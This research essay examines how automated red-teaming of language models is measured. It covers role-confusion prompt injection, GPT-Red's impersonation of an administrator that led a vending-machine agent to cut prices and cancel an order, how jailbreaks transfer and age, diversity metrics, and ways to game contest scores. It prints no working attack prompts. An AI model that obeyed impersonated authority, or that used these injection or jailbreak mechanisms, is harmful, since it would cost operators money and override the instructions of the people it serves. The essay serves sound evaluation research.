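To test this, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. They trained it on identical passages under different labels, so it could learn only how the labels affect the model. When they then gave the model passages whose style didn't match their labels, the probe mostly identified the source the passage sounded like rather than the one on the label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data with ordinary injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least role confusion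 to 70% in the group with the most.

That result is a correlation, but another experiment supports the causal claim. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the planted text to make the same argument without sounding like the trusted source, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The drop also makes it harder to separate new wording from a new mechanism, because here the wording was a large part of the mechanism.

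GPT-Red's discovery was new in the sense that existing fixes didn't stop the attack. But according to Ye and colleagues, the attack has the same underlying cause as earlier ones.

The two tests give different results when repairs are narrow. Say the garden center's developer blocks the tea question by training the assistant to refuse questions about drinks. A question about soap then gets through and looks like a new failure. If the developer had instead stopped the assistant from naming banned plants in any product, neither question would have worked, and nobody would have counted them as two weaknesses. Ye and colleagues believe that current defenses mostly memorize known attacks. If they are right, many apparently new failures are old ones that a narrow repair didn't cover.

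GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the fall in attack success on this model could reflect either kind of repair. It would help to test the model on attacks that imitate a trusted source in a way that neither GPT-Red nor its predecessors had tried.

GPT-Red also produced a clear example of an old idea working in a new domain. An AI agent runs a vending machine business in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers, orders stock and sets prices. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another expensive item to sell at that price, and cancel someone else's order. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red did this by posing as a trusted administrator. Impersonation is an old mechanism and fits the role-confusion account, but the failures were new to the people running the machine.

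### New goals and new models

An attack that depends on a general weakness should work on other models, while one that exploits a quirk of its original target may not. With RedDarwin, researchers can compare invented attacks with those built from older ones. Ma and colleagues developed its programs on 50 goals and four models. They then froze the programs and tested the top-scoring ones on 50 goals from another benchmark, using the same four models and three others.

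The group averages below come from averaging the paper's figures for individual programs.

| Programs | Original goals and models | New goals, original models | New goals, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 published | 50% | 39% | 37% |
| 5 revised | 85% | 79% | 66% |
| 3 combined | 98% | 95% | 72% |
| 3 invented | 97% | 85% | 55% |

The invented programs fell the most, from 97% to 55% overall. About 12 points of that drop came with the new goals and 30 with the new models. The combined programs lost 24 points when the models changed, and the revised ones lost 13.

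The published programs are a useful comparison because RedDarwin hadn't adapted them to the original four models. They lost less than two points when the models changed, so the new models don't seem much harder to attack in general. This suggests that RedDarwin's own programs, especially the ones it invented, had become fitted to the models used in development.

Yet most of the invented programs' disadvantage comes from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. They averaged 23% on it, compared with 58% for the revised programs and 46% for the published ones. On the other two new models, the invented programs averaged 71% and the revised ones 70%, while the combined programs did best with 84%.

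How Ma and colleagues chose the programs also affects the results. They picked the programs with the highest development scores from 10 inventions, 15 combinations, 47 revisions and 47 published methods. A program can top such a list partly by luck, so its score is likely to fall on a second test. The published programs lost 11 points on the new goals, nearly as much as the invented ones, so that much of the inventions' decline needs no explanation specific to inventions.

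The groups are also very small, and testing three inventions on three models can't show how well invented attacks transfer in general. With 50 goals, each program's success rate on each model has a margin of error of about 14 points either way when the rate is near 50%. The results still show that a development score of 97% is a poor predictor of success on an unfamiliar model. In an extreme case, an invention outside the top three achieved every goal on three of the original models and none on the fourth.

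Similarity between models may explain some of this. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models. Attacks transferred better between models that represented harmless prompts similarly, and when they were stronger on the original model. RedDarwin's invented attacks were very strong on their original targets, so on this account their poor results on Gemini would point to a difference in how the models represent prompts. But Ma and colleagues didn't measure that similarity.

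An invented attack that works on only one model still exposes a real failure for that model's developer to fix. But its poor transfer to other models weakens the claim that the attacker has discovered a general weakness in language models.

Poor transfer also matters less if the attacker can adapt the program. Ma and colleagues gave coding agents the whole collection, let them rewrite the programs, and allowed ten queries per goal. The best agent succeeded on 80% of goals against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was a somewhat familiar target, because RedDarwin had used its relative GPT-5.6 Luna in development.

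In a smaller test on Gemini with 20 goals, one agent succeeded on 25% of the goals with no programs from the collection, 50% with the published ones and 75% with all of them. Another went from 30% with none to 50% with all. These figures are rough because each goal is worth five percentage points, but both agents clearly did better with old attacks to work from.

### How stored attacks age

Before revision, RedDarwin's 47 published attacks succeeded only 18.8% of the time on average against the four development models. Most of them had presumably done much better on the models of their day. Grouping them by year of publication gives a less orderly picture than one might expect:

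| Year | Attacks | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 10% |
| 2024 | 20 | 21% |
| 2025 | 7 | 10% |
| 2026 | 10 | 30% |

On average, the newest attacks did best, but those from 2024 did twice as well as those from 2025. These averages also come from the paper's figures for individual attacks, and they cover small groups of very different methods. They suggest that age is only a rough guide to whether an attack still works, so it would be a mistake to discard everything older than a year or two.

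Revision made many of the old attacks work again, improving 44 of the 47 and raising their average ASR to 47.3%. The ASR of one 2023 attack rose from 0.5% to 95%. These results support Ma and colleagues' view that old mechanisms are still useful. But revision may change almost everything else in an attack, so the additions could account for most of the improvement. Ma and colleagues could check this by testing the additions without the old mechanism.

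General strategies should stay effective longer than exact prompts, because the attacker can write a new prompt each time. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested this with the library of 21 strategies that AutoDAN-Turbo had built by attacking Llama 2 7B. They kept the library and the attacker fixed, and the ASR was 27.5% on Llama 2 7B and between 32% and 48% on six other models. The strategies evidently carried over, although some of those models were probably easier targets. Another AutoDAN-Turbo library also carried over well to unfamiliar requests.

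These tests changed the target or the requests, but all the models came from the same period. On RedDarwin's four development models, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged just 13.5%. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of aging, because Ma and colleagues ran their own version of the method and counted only responses with the judge's top score. The method did far better in Zhang and colleagues' tests on two other recent models. To measure how the original 21 strategies have aged, someone would need to run them on old and new models with the same attacker, judge and number of attempts.

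GPT-Red's attacks have been tested this way, at least over a few versions of one developer's models. Wallace and colleagues collected attacks from its training and replayed them on held-out versions of GPT, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on the later ones. Because the attacks stayed the same, the difference must come from the models or from chance. But they don't give the success rates, and a ratio of two could mean a fall from 90% to 45%, which would leave a serious problem, or from 2% to 1%.

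Holding models out is important in a comparison like this. Suppose models A and B are equally safe, and each of 1,000 attacks has a 10% chance of working on either. Suppose also that an attack that works once on a model always works on it, and that success on A is independent of success on B. If a tester stores the roughly 100 attacks that work on A, those attacks will succeed 100% of the time on A and about 10% of the time on B. B will look ten times safer only because the tester used A to choose the attacks.

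### Replay as a regression test

Replaying stored attacks can show whether a known failure has come back, though it can't reveal a mechanism that nobody has recorded. If the tea question stopped working in March and works again after an update in June, the developer knows that the update undid the repair. A fresh search might find the same failure, but it might also use all its attempts on other attacks. Even if it did find the failure, the developer would need a record to recognize it as an old one.

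Such comparisons have to keep everything except the target the same. Fang and colleagues ran 30 published attacks on ten models with the same goals, judge and software. They argue that robustness figures quickly go out of date because new attacks appear and people retune or combine old ones. Their system takes an average of 28 minutes to turn a paper into a working attack, so a developer could add new attacks to a replay set soon after they are published.

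To find out whether an update made a model safer, a developer should run the same attack code on both versions rather than compare a replay with the success rate in the original paper. When Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks under the original papers' conditions, the success rates averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but this average was small because overestimates and underestimates largely canceled out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it.

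Trying each attack once is often not enough, since models can give different replies to the same prompt. If a returning fault makes an attack work 20% of the time, it takes 14 independent replays to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. A developer with thousands of stored attacks may be unable to replay them all that many times, and could replay those with the most serious consequences more times than the rest.

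When every replay fails, the developer may have fixed the weakness or only taught the model to recognize the stored prompts. Replaying each attack along with several rewordings helps tell these apart.

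## How evaluations should measure and credit diversity

Suppose two red-teaming agents each attack the garden center's assistant 100 times. Agent A succeeds 80 times and Agent B 50 times, so A has the higher attack success rate. But A's successes cover only four types of failure, while B's cover 20.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 80 | 50 |
| Failure types | 4 | 20 |
| Types seen once | 0 | 8 |
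| Types seen twice | 0 | 5 |
| Types seen more often | 4, with 20 successes each | 3 with four successes each, 4 with five each |

A developer would probably learn more from B, but someone has to sort the successes into types before anyone can compare 4 types with 20. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because they compare unlike things or use measurements of low validity. Counts of failure types have the same problem. If one labeler sorted A's successes and another who draws finer distinctions sorted B's, the gap might be due only to how they labeled.

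### Distance between attacks

Some measures score how much attacks differ from one another without sorting them into types. Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, takes little compute, but it can overstate or understate how different attacks are. "Which flower goes into tart red tea?" and "What blossom gives a sour crimson brew its taste?" use the same idea with almost no words in common. "Please read me the label on the tea" and "Please read me the note on the delivery" share most of their words, but the second could work through text planted in the note, which is a separate weakness.

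Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but the usual score, the average distance over all pairs of attacks, can hide how many ideas there are. For example, suppose an attacker produces 50 copies each of two questions, with a distance of 0.6 between the questions. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 are mixed, so the average distance is 0.30. A second attacker produces ten copies each of ten questions, with a distance of 0.3 between any two questions, and the average is 0.27. The attacker with two ideas therefore scores higher than the one with ten. Tava's attack diversity retention is a ratio of such averages, so it can miss the same difference.

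Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, by Wang and colleagues, makes a more basic criticism. Two prompts can be far apart in wording or embedding space without being different attacks, and any threshold for "different enough" is hard to choose. If it is too strict, the system discards good attacks, and if it is too lax, near-copies accumulate.

### Counting groups of similar attacks

Counting clusters, or groups of similar attacks, would give a more natural figure, such as "12 kinds of attack", but the count depends on how the evaluator measures similarity and groups the attacks. Shelar and Desell (2026) tested both choices in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. Their system evolves prompts and sorts them into groups called species. It normally uses these species when choosing parent prompts, so that one successful species doesn't take over the search.

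They measured similarity by the distance between embeddings and, separately, with a model that estimates whether each of two prompts implies the other. They also grouped prompts in two ways. In the first, a prompt joins a group if it is close to the group's best-scoring member. In the second, prompts join through chains of neighbors. For example, a question about herbal tea might be close to one about bedtime drinks, which is close to one about sleeping better, which is close to one about mattresses. All four would be in one group, even though tea and mattresses have little in common.

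An evaluator could have reported as few as 10 or as many as 463 kinds of attack from the same 3,139 prompts, depending on the similarity measure and the grouping method. With the same similarity threshold, embeddings produced 356 groups around leaders and 167 through chains. The implication measure produced 463 groups around leaders but only 10 through chains, and the largest of those 10 contained 96% of the grouped prompts. About 81% of the prompts grouped through chains based on the implication measure were off their group's topic, compared with 2% for chains based on embeddings.

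Shelar and Desell then ran the evolutionary search with each combination and also without any grouping. Each setup had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations. The score is a moderation model's 0-to-1 rating of the illicit content in the target's response, with a penalty for refusals.

| Similarity measure | How groups form | Median number of groups | Median of the top 50 prompts' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
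| Embeddings | Around a leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Through chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Around a leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Through chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No groups | – | 0.60 |

The top 50 prompts became more alike in every setup as the search went on, and neither way of forming groups consistently slowed this. Setups with more groups didn't consistently have more varied top prompts. The setup with a median of two groups tied for the highest score, though the differences between chains and leaders could be due to chance.

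Counts can mislead when used to measure diversity. In the top band of scores, embeddings with chains produced 21 groups that covered 20 topics. The implication measure with chains left 70 prompts in that band ungrouped. These covered only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to a single starting prompt. Counting each ungrouped prompt as its own type would credit the second setup with more than three times as much variety as the first, even though it covered about a third as many topics.

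The experiment used one small model from 2024 as both attacker and target, and one moderation model as the judge. The two ways of forming groups also differed in which old prompts they kept, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. Both measures compared the prompts, so they don't show that the target behaved differently. The warning about counting groups doesn't depend on these limitations, because the fixed collection produced very different counts before the search started.

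### Coverage and evenness

Archive coverage avoids the question of how to form groups by fixing the categories in advance, but one idea can fill many cells. Wang and colleagues note that an attack style is usually easy to transfer from one risk category to another. In their grid, a single style that works for every risk fills 14 of the 154 cells, or 9%. Two attacks that exploit separate weaknesses can also fall into the same cell and count only once.

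Evenness indices come from ecology, where they describe how evenly the animals in a sample are spread over species. If p is the share of successes in each type and S is the number of types, then

Shannon evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln S

Simpson diversity = 1 − Σ p²

Simpson's index is the chance that two successes, drawn at random with replacement, belong to different types. For the two systems in the example, the indices disagree:

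| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon evenness | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Simpson diversity | 0.75 | 0.93 |

A scores perfectly on Shannon evenness because it uses each of its four attack types equally often. Evenness divides Shannon entropy by ln S, where S is the number of types, and this removes the credit for having more types. Raising e to the undivided entropy gives the effective number of types, which is 4 for A and about 16 for B. This is a more sensible measure if the aim is to reward variety.

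In Toh and colleagues' comparison, Ruby Teaming scored 0.95 on Shannon evenness and 0.90 on Simpson diversity, against 0.89 and 0.87 for Rainbow Teaming. They calculated these scores from success rates in 11 risk categories, so the scores measure how evenly success was spread over risks, not how many different tricks produced it. Both systems failed completely in one category, yet Ruby Teaming still scored 0.95 on Shannon evenness. An attacker that succeeded 1% of the time in every category would score a perfect 1 on that index, so evenness is only meaningful alongside a success rate.

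### Inputs, behavior and causes

The choice of diversity measure depends on what must differ between two successful attacks for both to earn credit. This could be the input, the target's behavior or the underlying cause.

| Two successes | Input | Behavior | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the tea question, both of which get "hibiscus" | Different | Same | Same |
| Two planted delivery notes, one of which gets "hibiscus" and the other a refund | Different | Different | Same |
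| The tea question and a planted delivery note, both of which get "hibiscus" | Different | Same | Different |

Credit for different inputs is the easiest to award and to earn, since the attacker only has to reword an input. Such credit has some use because a developer training the assistant against the tea question needs many versions of it.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for measuring diversity by behavior. They test systems that learn to make a sequence of decisions, such as driving a car, and argue that a tester shouldn't simply collect as many failures as possible, because many inputs may lead to similar crashes. They use quality-diversity search to look for starting situations in which the system fails in different ways. With no larger budget, it produced more varied faults than a dedicated testing tool. In the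 garden center example, their approach would separate the refund from the plant name, which is right because the refund costs the business money.

But it would treat the tea question and the delivery note as one failure. They have different causes, so the developer needs two repairs, and if the evaluation gives no credit for finding the second cause, an attacker has no reason to look for it. Rankings of red-teaming agents should therefore give most of the credit for finding distinct causes. Behavior matters more to someone deciding whether to release the assistant, because customers suffer the consequences whatever the cause. However, an evaluator can observe inputs and behavior but has to infer causes.

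### Fifty-seven thousand crashes and nine bugs

Software testers faced this problem years earlier. A fuzzer is a program that feeds many randomly altered inputs to another program to make it crash. Thousands of crashes may come from one mistake in the code, so testers need to know which ones are duplicates. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found that only about a quarter counted bugs directly. Most counted crashes after using a rule of thumb to remove apparent duplicates.

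One common rule for counting unique crashes came from AFL, a popular fuzzer. It measures behavior, treating a crash as unique if the program took a new path through its code before crashing. To check this rule, Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs for an old version of a small program and ran each one on 812 later versions. When an input stopped causing a crash, they credited it to the bug that the version had fixed. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

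The overcounting also distorted a comparison between fuzzers. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, and the difference was highly statistically significant. But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference narrowly missed significance.

A second rule, stack hashing, groups crashes by the functions that were running when the program failed. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), it is one of the oldest and most widely used methods, but no one had directly tested its assumption that similar crashes come from similar bugs. In Klees and colleagues' data, it did much better than AFL's rule, producing 595 groups for the nine bugs, but about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug had caused only two crashes, and both fell into groups shared with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per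 group could have missed it.

Grouping attacks by embeddings could fail in the same two ways, by splitting one weakness into dozens of types or by merging a rare weakness with a common one. Merging is worse because it can hide a weakness that only two attacks in 57,000 exposed, while splitting inflates the count and wastes time.

### Counting a failure only if it survives earlier repairs

Klees and colleagues define a distinct bug by its repair. If one minimal fix stops two crashes, the crashes have the same cause. An evaluator could apply this to a language model as follows:

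1. Take the first success, count it, and repair the target.
2. Check that reworded versions of the attack now fail and that ordinary requests still work.
3. Run all the remaining successes on the repaired target. Those that now fail earn nothing.
4. Take one that still works, count it as a new failure, and repeat.

Counting the repairs a target needs is the most convincing way to count causes, because that number is what the developer cares about. Rewording an attack earns no extra credit if the repair covers the new wording. The repair loop resembles the retraining in Active Attacks, by Yun and colleagues, but it scores attacks instead of generating them.

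Counting flaws by the repairs that fix them is much harder with models than with ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a mistake by adding one check to the code. Even so, Klees and colleagues had to make sure that crashes hadn't stopped by accident, and they had to split one batch of changes into five separate fixes. Nobody can divide the effects of training a model so neatly, so the count depends on how broad each repair is.

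The order of repairs also affects how many failures are counted. Suppose the repair for the tea question covers only drinks, while the repair for the soap question covers all products. Repairing tea first gives two failures, because the soap question still works, but repairing soap first gives one. The evaluator can avoid this by making a separately repaired copy of the target for each success and testing every other success on that copy. If each repair stops the other attack, the two clearly belong together. If only one does, the evaluator can report that they overlap. For B's 20 types, this takes 20 repaired copies and 380 cross-tests, with several attempts in each.

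Outside testers usually can't retrain a commercial model, but they could put a filter or an extra instruction in front of it as a makeshift patch. That would show which attacks a single patch can stop, though it wouldn't fix the weakness inside the model.

The rule favors attackers that keep searching after a repair and gives almost no credit for a store of near-identical successes. A tester who chooses the repairs can game it by making them as narrow as possible, so that more attacks survive, while a developer who wants a low count has an incentive to make them as broad as possible. A third party should therefore make the repairs, or at least decide before the test what counts as a good one.

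### Estimating how many types remain

System B has found 20 types, but it might find more if it continued. The types it has seen only once are the best evidence. If someone removed one of B's 50 successes at random, there would be an 8 in 50 chance that it was the only example of its type, and the other 49 would then give no hint that the type existed. The Good-Turing estimate uses the same ratio for the next success:

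chance of a new type = types seen once / number of successes

The chance that a successful attack is of a new type is 8/50, or 0.16, for B and 0/80 for A. Half of B's attempts succeed, so its chance of finding a new type is about 0.08 per attempt.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this method from ecology into software testing, with each test input as an animal and each bug or path through the code as a species. He also uses Chao1, which estimates the total number of types. If S is the number of types seen, n the number of successes, and f₁ and f₂ the numbers of types seen once and twice, then

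total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

For B, this is 20 + (49/50) × 64/10, or about 26.3. A simpler version that omits the 49/50 gives 26.4. Either figure is best read as a minimum, because a small sample may miss extremely rare types.

Other estimators give different results. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the same ideas to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers could have. One estimator it builds on divides the number of types seen by 1 minus the Good-Turing figure. For B, that gives 20/0.84, or 23.8. For A, it gives 4, the number of types already seen. If every success were of a different type, the estimate would be undefined because the divisor would be zero.

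A forecast of how many new types a limited amount of further testing will find is often more useful than an estimate of the total. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) restates the Good-Toulmin estimate, which makes such a forecast. For a second batch as large as the first, the estimate is the number of types seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. For B, this gives 8 − 5 + 0 − 3 + 4 = 4, so another 50 successes should reveal about four new types. The estimate becomes unstable for larger batches. For another 100 successes, the terms are multiplied by 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the forecast rises to 76 new types.

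Because these methods depend on types seen once, they are very sensitive to mistakes. If the judge was wrong about three of B's eight rarest successes, removing them would lower Good-Turing from 0.16 to 0.11 and Chao1 from 26.3 to 19.4. Labeling errors can also raise the estimates. If a labeler misfiled five of A's 80 successes as five new types, A's estimated chance of a new type would rise from 0 to 0.06. Böhme notes that ecologists have the same problem, citing a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two photos showed the same species of bumblebee. Evaluators should check the rare successes first and see whether each one works again.

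A may still have types left to find despite its zero, because a type that makes up 1% of its successes has a 45% chance of not appearing in a sample of 80. The assistant also has more than four weaknesses, since B found 20 in it. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) defines what a fuzzer can reach in terms of that fuzzer's own search space. The estimate of 26 types likewise describes only what B can find.

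### Why adaptive attackers break the estimates

All of these formulas assume that each type's chance of coming up stays the same from draw to draw. Böhme explains that a fuzzer can be strongly biased without breaking this assumption, as long as the bias stays fixed. An attacker would satisfy it if it had fixed weights and no memory, chose each goal at random, and made one attempt per goal. Most red-teaming agents don't satisfy it because they learn as they go.

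AFL has a similar problem because it stores every input that reaches a new path and uses it to create more. In one of Böhme's runs, on a program that decodes images, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 after almost six hours. Then AFL reached a new part of the code, and by 12 hours it had found nearly 5,000. The estimate made before the jump did not predict it. Böhme found that such errors shrank later in a run, when AFL rarely discovered anything that changed its behavior.

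Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts. A tester who relied on them might stop a run that would need to be many times longer to reach an acceptable risk.

The estimates can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that this happens when one test reveals several new things at once. In their example, the first run of a program reaches 23 blocks of code, each seen once, so Good-Turing gives 23/1, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one thing seen in no other test. On real programs, their median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. The same can happen in red-teaming, because one conversation can combine several techniques. If the eight types that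 B saw once had come from just five conversations, the better estimate would be 5/50, not 8/50.

It isn't clear when an estimate becomes safe to use. One proposal is to wait until as many types have been seen twice as once. B hasn't reached that point, with eight types seen once and five seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) plans to test the proposal on fuzzers, and notes that earlier evaluations found the estimates too low. But *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) says that existing estimators often give values that are too high. If researchers can't predict the direction of the error for fuzzers, they have little basis for assuming it for red-teaming agents.

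Whether Good-Turing overestimates or underestimates the chance of finding a new type probably depends on the agent's design. An attacker that imitates its stored successes becomes less likely to find new types as its store fills, so the estimate can be too high. Suppose B found all 20 types in its first 25 successes and only repeated stored types in its next 25. Good-Turing would still give 0.16. For an attacker rewarded for novelty, the estimate could be too low, because the attacker gets better at avoiding what it has already done.

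Good-Turing estimation fails if an attacker never repeats a type. Every type has then appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new type is 100% right up to the moment the attacker runs out of types. Böhme says his framework doesn't apply to testing tools designed to take a new path every time. Zymet and colleagues' system comes close to this, since it blocks any combination of ingredients that has already worked.

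The evaluator can avoid this problem by freezing the attacker's memory and weights, then having it make a new batch of attempts that can't influence one another. The estimate is valid for the frozen attacker but doesn't predict what it would find if it kept learning. Repeating the test at several stages of learning would show whether the attacker's chance of finding something new was falling, though each repeat would use some extra budget.

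### Budgets and cost curves

Even when attackers have the same budget and the attempts used to fill any memory count toward it, the size of the budget can decide which attacker wins. Suppose one attacker uses 1,000 attempts to build a memory and then finds a new failure every 10 attempts, while another has no memory and finds one every 30. With a budget of 1,200 attempts, the first finds 20 failures and the second finds 40. With 3,000, the first finds 200 and the second finds 100. A larger budget favors memory, so whoever sets the budget can choose the result.

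In a fuzzing study, Klees and colleagues found that AFL led AFLFast on one program after six hours but trailed it after 24, with both differences statistically significant. A curve of distinct failures against total resources used would show such a crossover, which a single figure hides. The curve for an attacker with a memory should start at the resources used to build that memory, not at zero.

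Curves still need repeated runs. In the same study, one run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. Choosing which run to publish could have made either fuzzer look better. No single run found all nine bugs in the program with 57,142 crashes, so a comparison based on one run can miss rare failures that the same tool finds in another.

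People can game a budget rule by leaving out some of the resources their system used. They might describe the runs that filled its memory as research and not count them, or choose a unit that makes the system look efficient. A limit on attempts favors an attacker that reasons at length before each one, while a limit on tokens favors an attacker that makes many quick attempts. Reporting attempts, tokens and money together makes the rule harder to game.

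### Starting libraries

An attacker's starting material can affect results as much as its search method. In one program, the fuzzer AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file but only 24 when it started from a small working example, about the same as AFL's 23. Klees and colleagues found that most fuzzing papers treated the choice of starting file casually. Red-teaming researchers should therefore disclose the attacker's starting library and, if possible, run every system from both an empty library and a common one. Publishing working attacks could be dangerous, but a developer could show them to the evaluator in confidence.

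Judging novelty also requires disclosure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* measures novelty against the attacker's seeds, public benchmarks and known families of attack, and counts only failures from prompts that the system wrote or refined during the run. That stops an attacker from submitting its library unchanged, but an attacker could still change a few words in a stored prompt and call it "refined".

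This rule works for agents with explicit libraries, but a developer could get around it by training an attacker on a collection of attacks and then declaring that it started with an empty library. The disclosure should therefore include the attacker's training data and the examples in its instructions.

### Held-out targets

Testing an attacker on targets it has never seen shows whether it can do more than repeat what worked on a familiar model. AFLFast generally beat AFL on one family of programs but had no statistically significant advantage on two image-processing programs. Testing only on the first family would have missed this. Held-out targets favor general strategies and attackers that adjust to the target's replies over stored prompts that fit one model closely.

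That penalty can be unfair, because a failure on only one target still matters to that target's developer. Evaluations should therefore score transfer separately.

A held-out target can also be partly familiar to the attacker. An attacker developed on one version of a model will have an advantage on the next version. In a public contest, entrants who can submit many times can learn about the hidden target from their scores. Limiting submissions and using a new target for the final round would help.

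### Severity and contest scores

Without severity weights, 20 ways of getting the assistant to name a plant count for more than four ways of getting a customer's address. Weights correct this, but choosing them is subjective and can determine the ranking. Suppose agent A finds four severe types of failure and agent B finds 20 trivial ones. If a severe failure is worth ten trivial ones, A wins 40 to 20. If it is worth three, B wins 20 to 12.

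Severity weights tend to favor reuse, because an attacker with a proven method can apply it to the most serious goals. They also encourage exaggeration, since a tester can describe a minor leak as the first step towards a disaster. An attacker could take one weakness, such as trust in delivery notes, and collect points for every harm it makes possible. To prevent this, an evaluator could score each weakness once, by the severity of the worst result the attacker demonstrated.

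*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* keeps severity apart from its other measures and reports six in all. That is better than a single number, but each of the six could still improve without the attacker finding any more weaknesses:

| Measure | What it records | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | Distinct confirmed failures per unit of time | Use more hardware, or split one failure into several |
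| Coverage | Threat categories, out of six, with a failure | Find one trivial failure in each |
| Severity | Potential impact | Pick dramatic goals and overstate the results |
| False positives | Errors that experts find in a sample | Submit only obvious, familiar failures |
| Reproducibility | Whether the failure happens again in separate trials | Submit only old attacks with a good record |
| Novelty | Distance from known attacks | Use odd wording or add irrelevant text |

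There is a trade-off between reproducibility and novelty. Stored attacks do well on reproducibility because someone has already tested them, while searching for new attacks should do better on novelty.

A contest has to turn measures like these into one ranking. If the organizers just add up points, a very novel failure that hardly matters can beat a serious one, and an entrant can make up for attacks that rarely work by submitting strange ones. It would be better to treat some measures as entry conditions, so that a failure earns points only if it recurs in, say, three of ten new trials and passes a human check. The organizers would then group the qualifying failures by cause and award points once per cause, weighted by severity. An entrant could still gain by arguing that one cause is really two. The best way to settle that dispute is to repair the target and retest both attacks.
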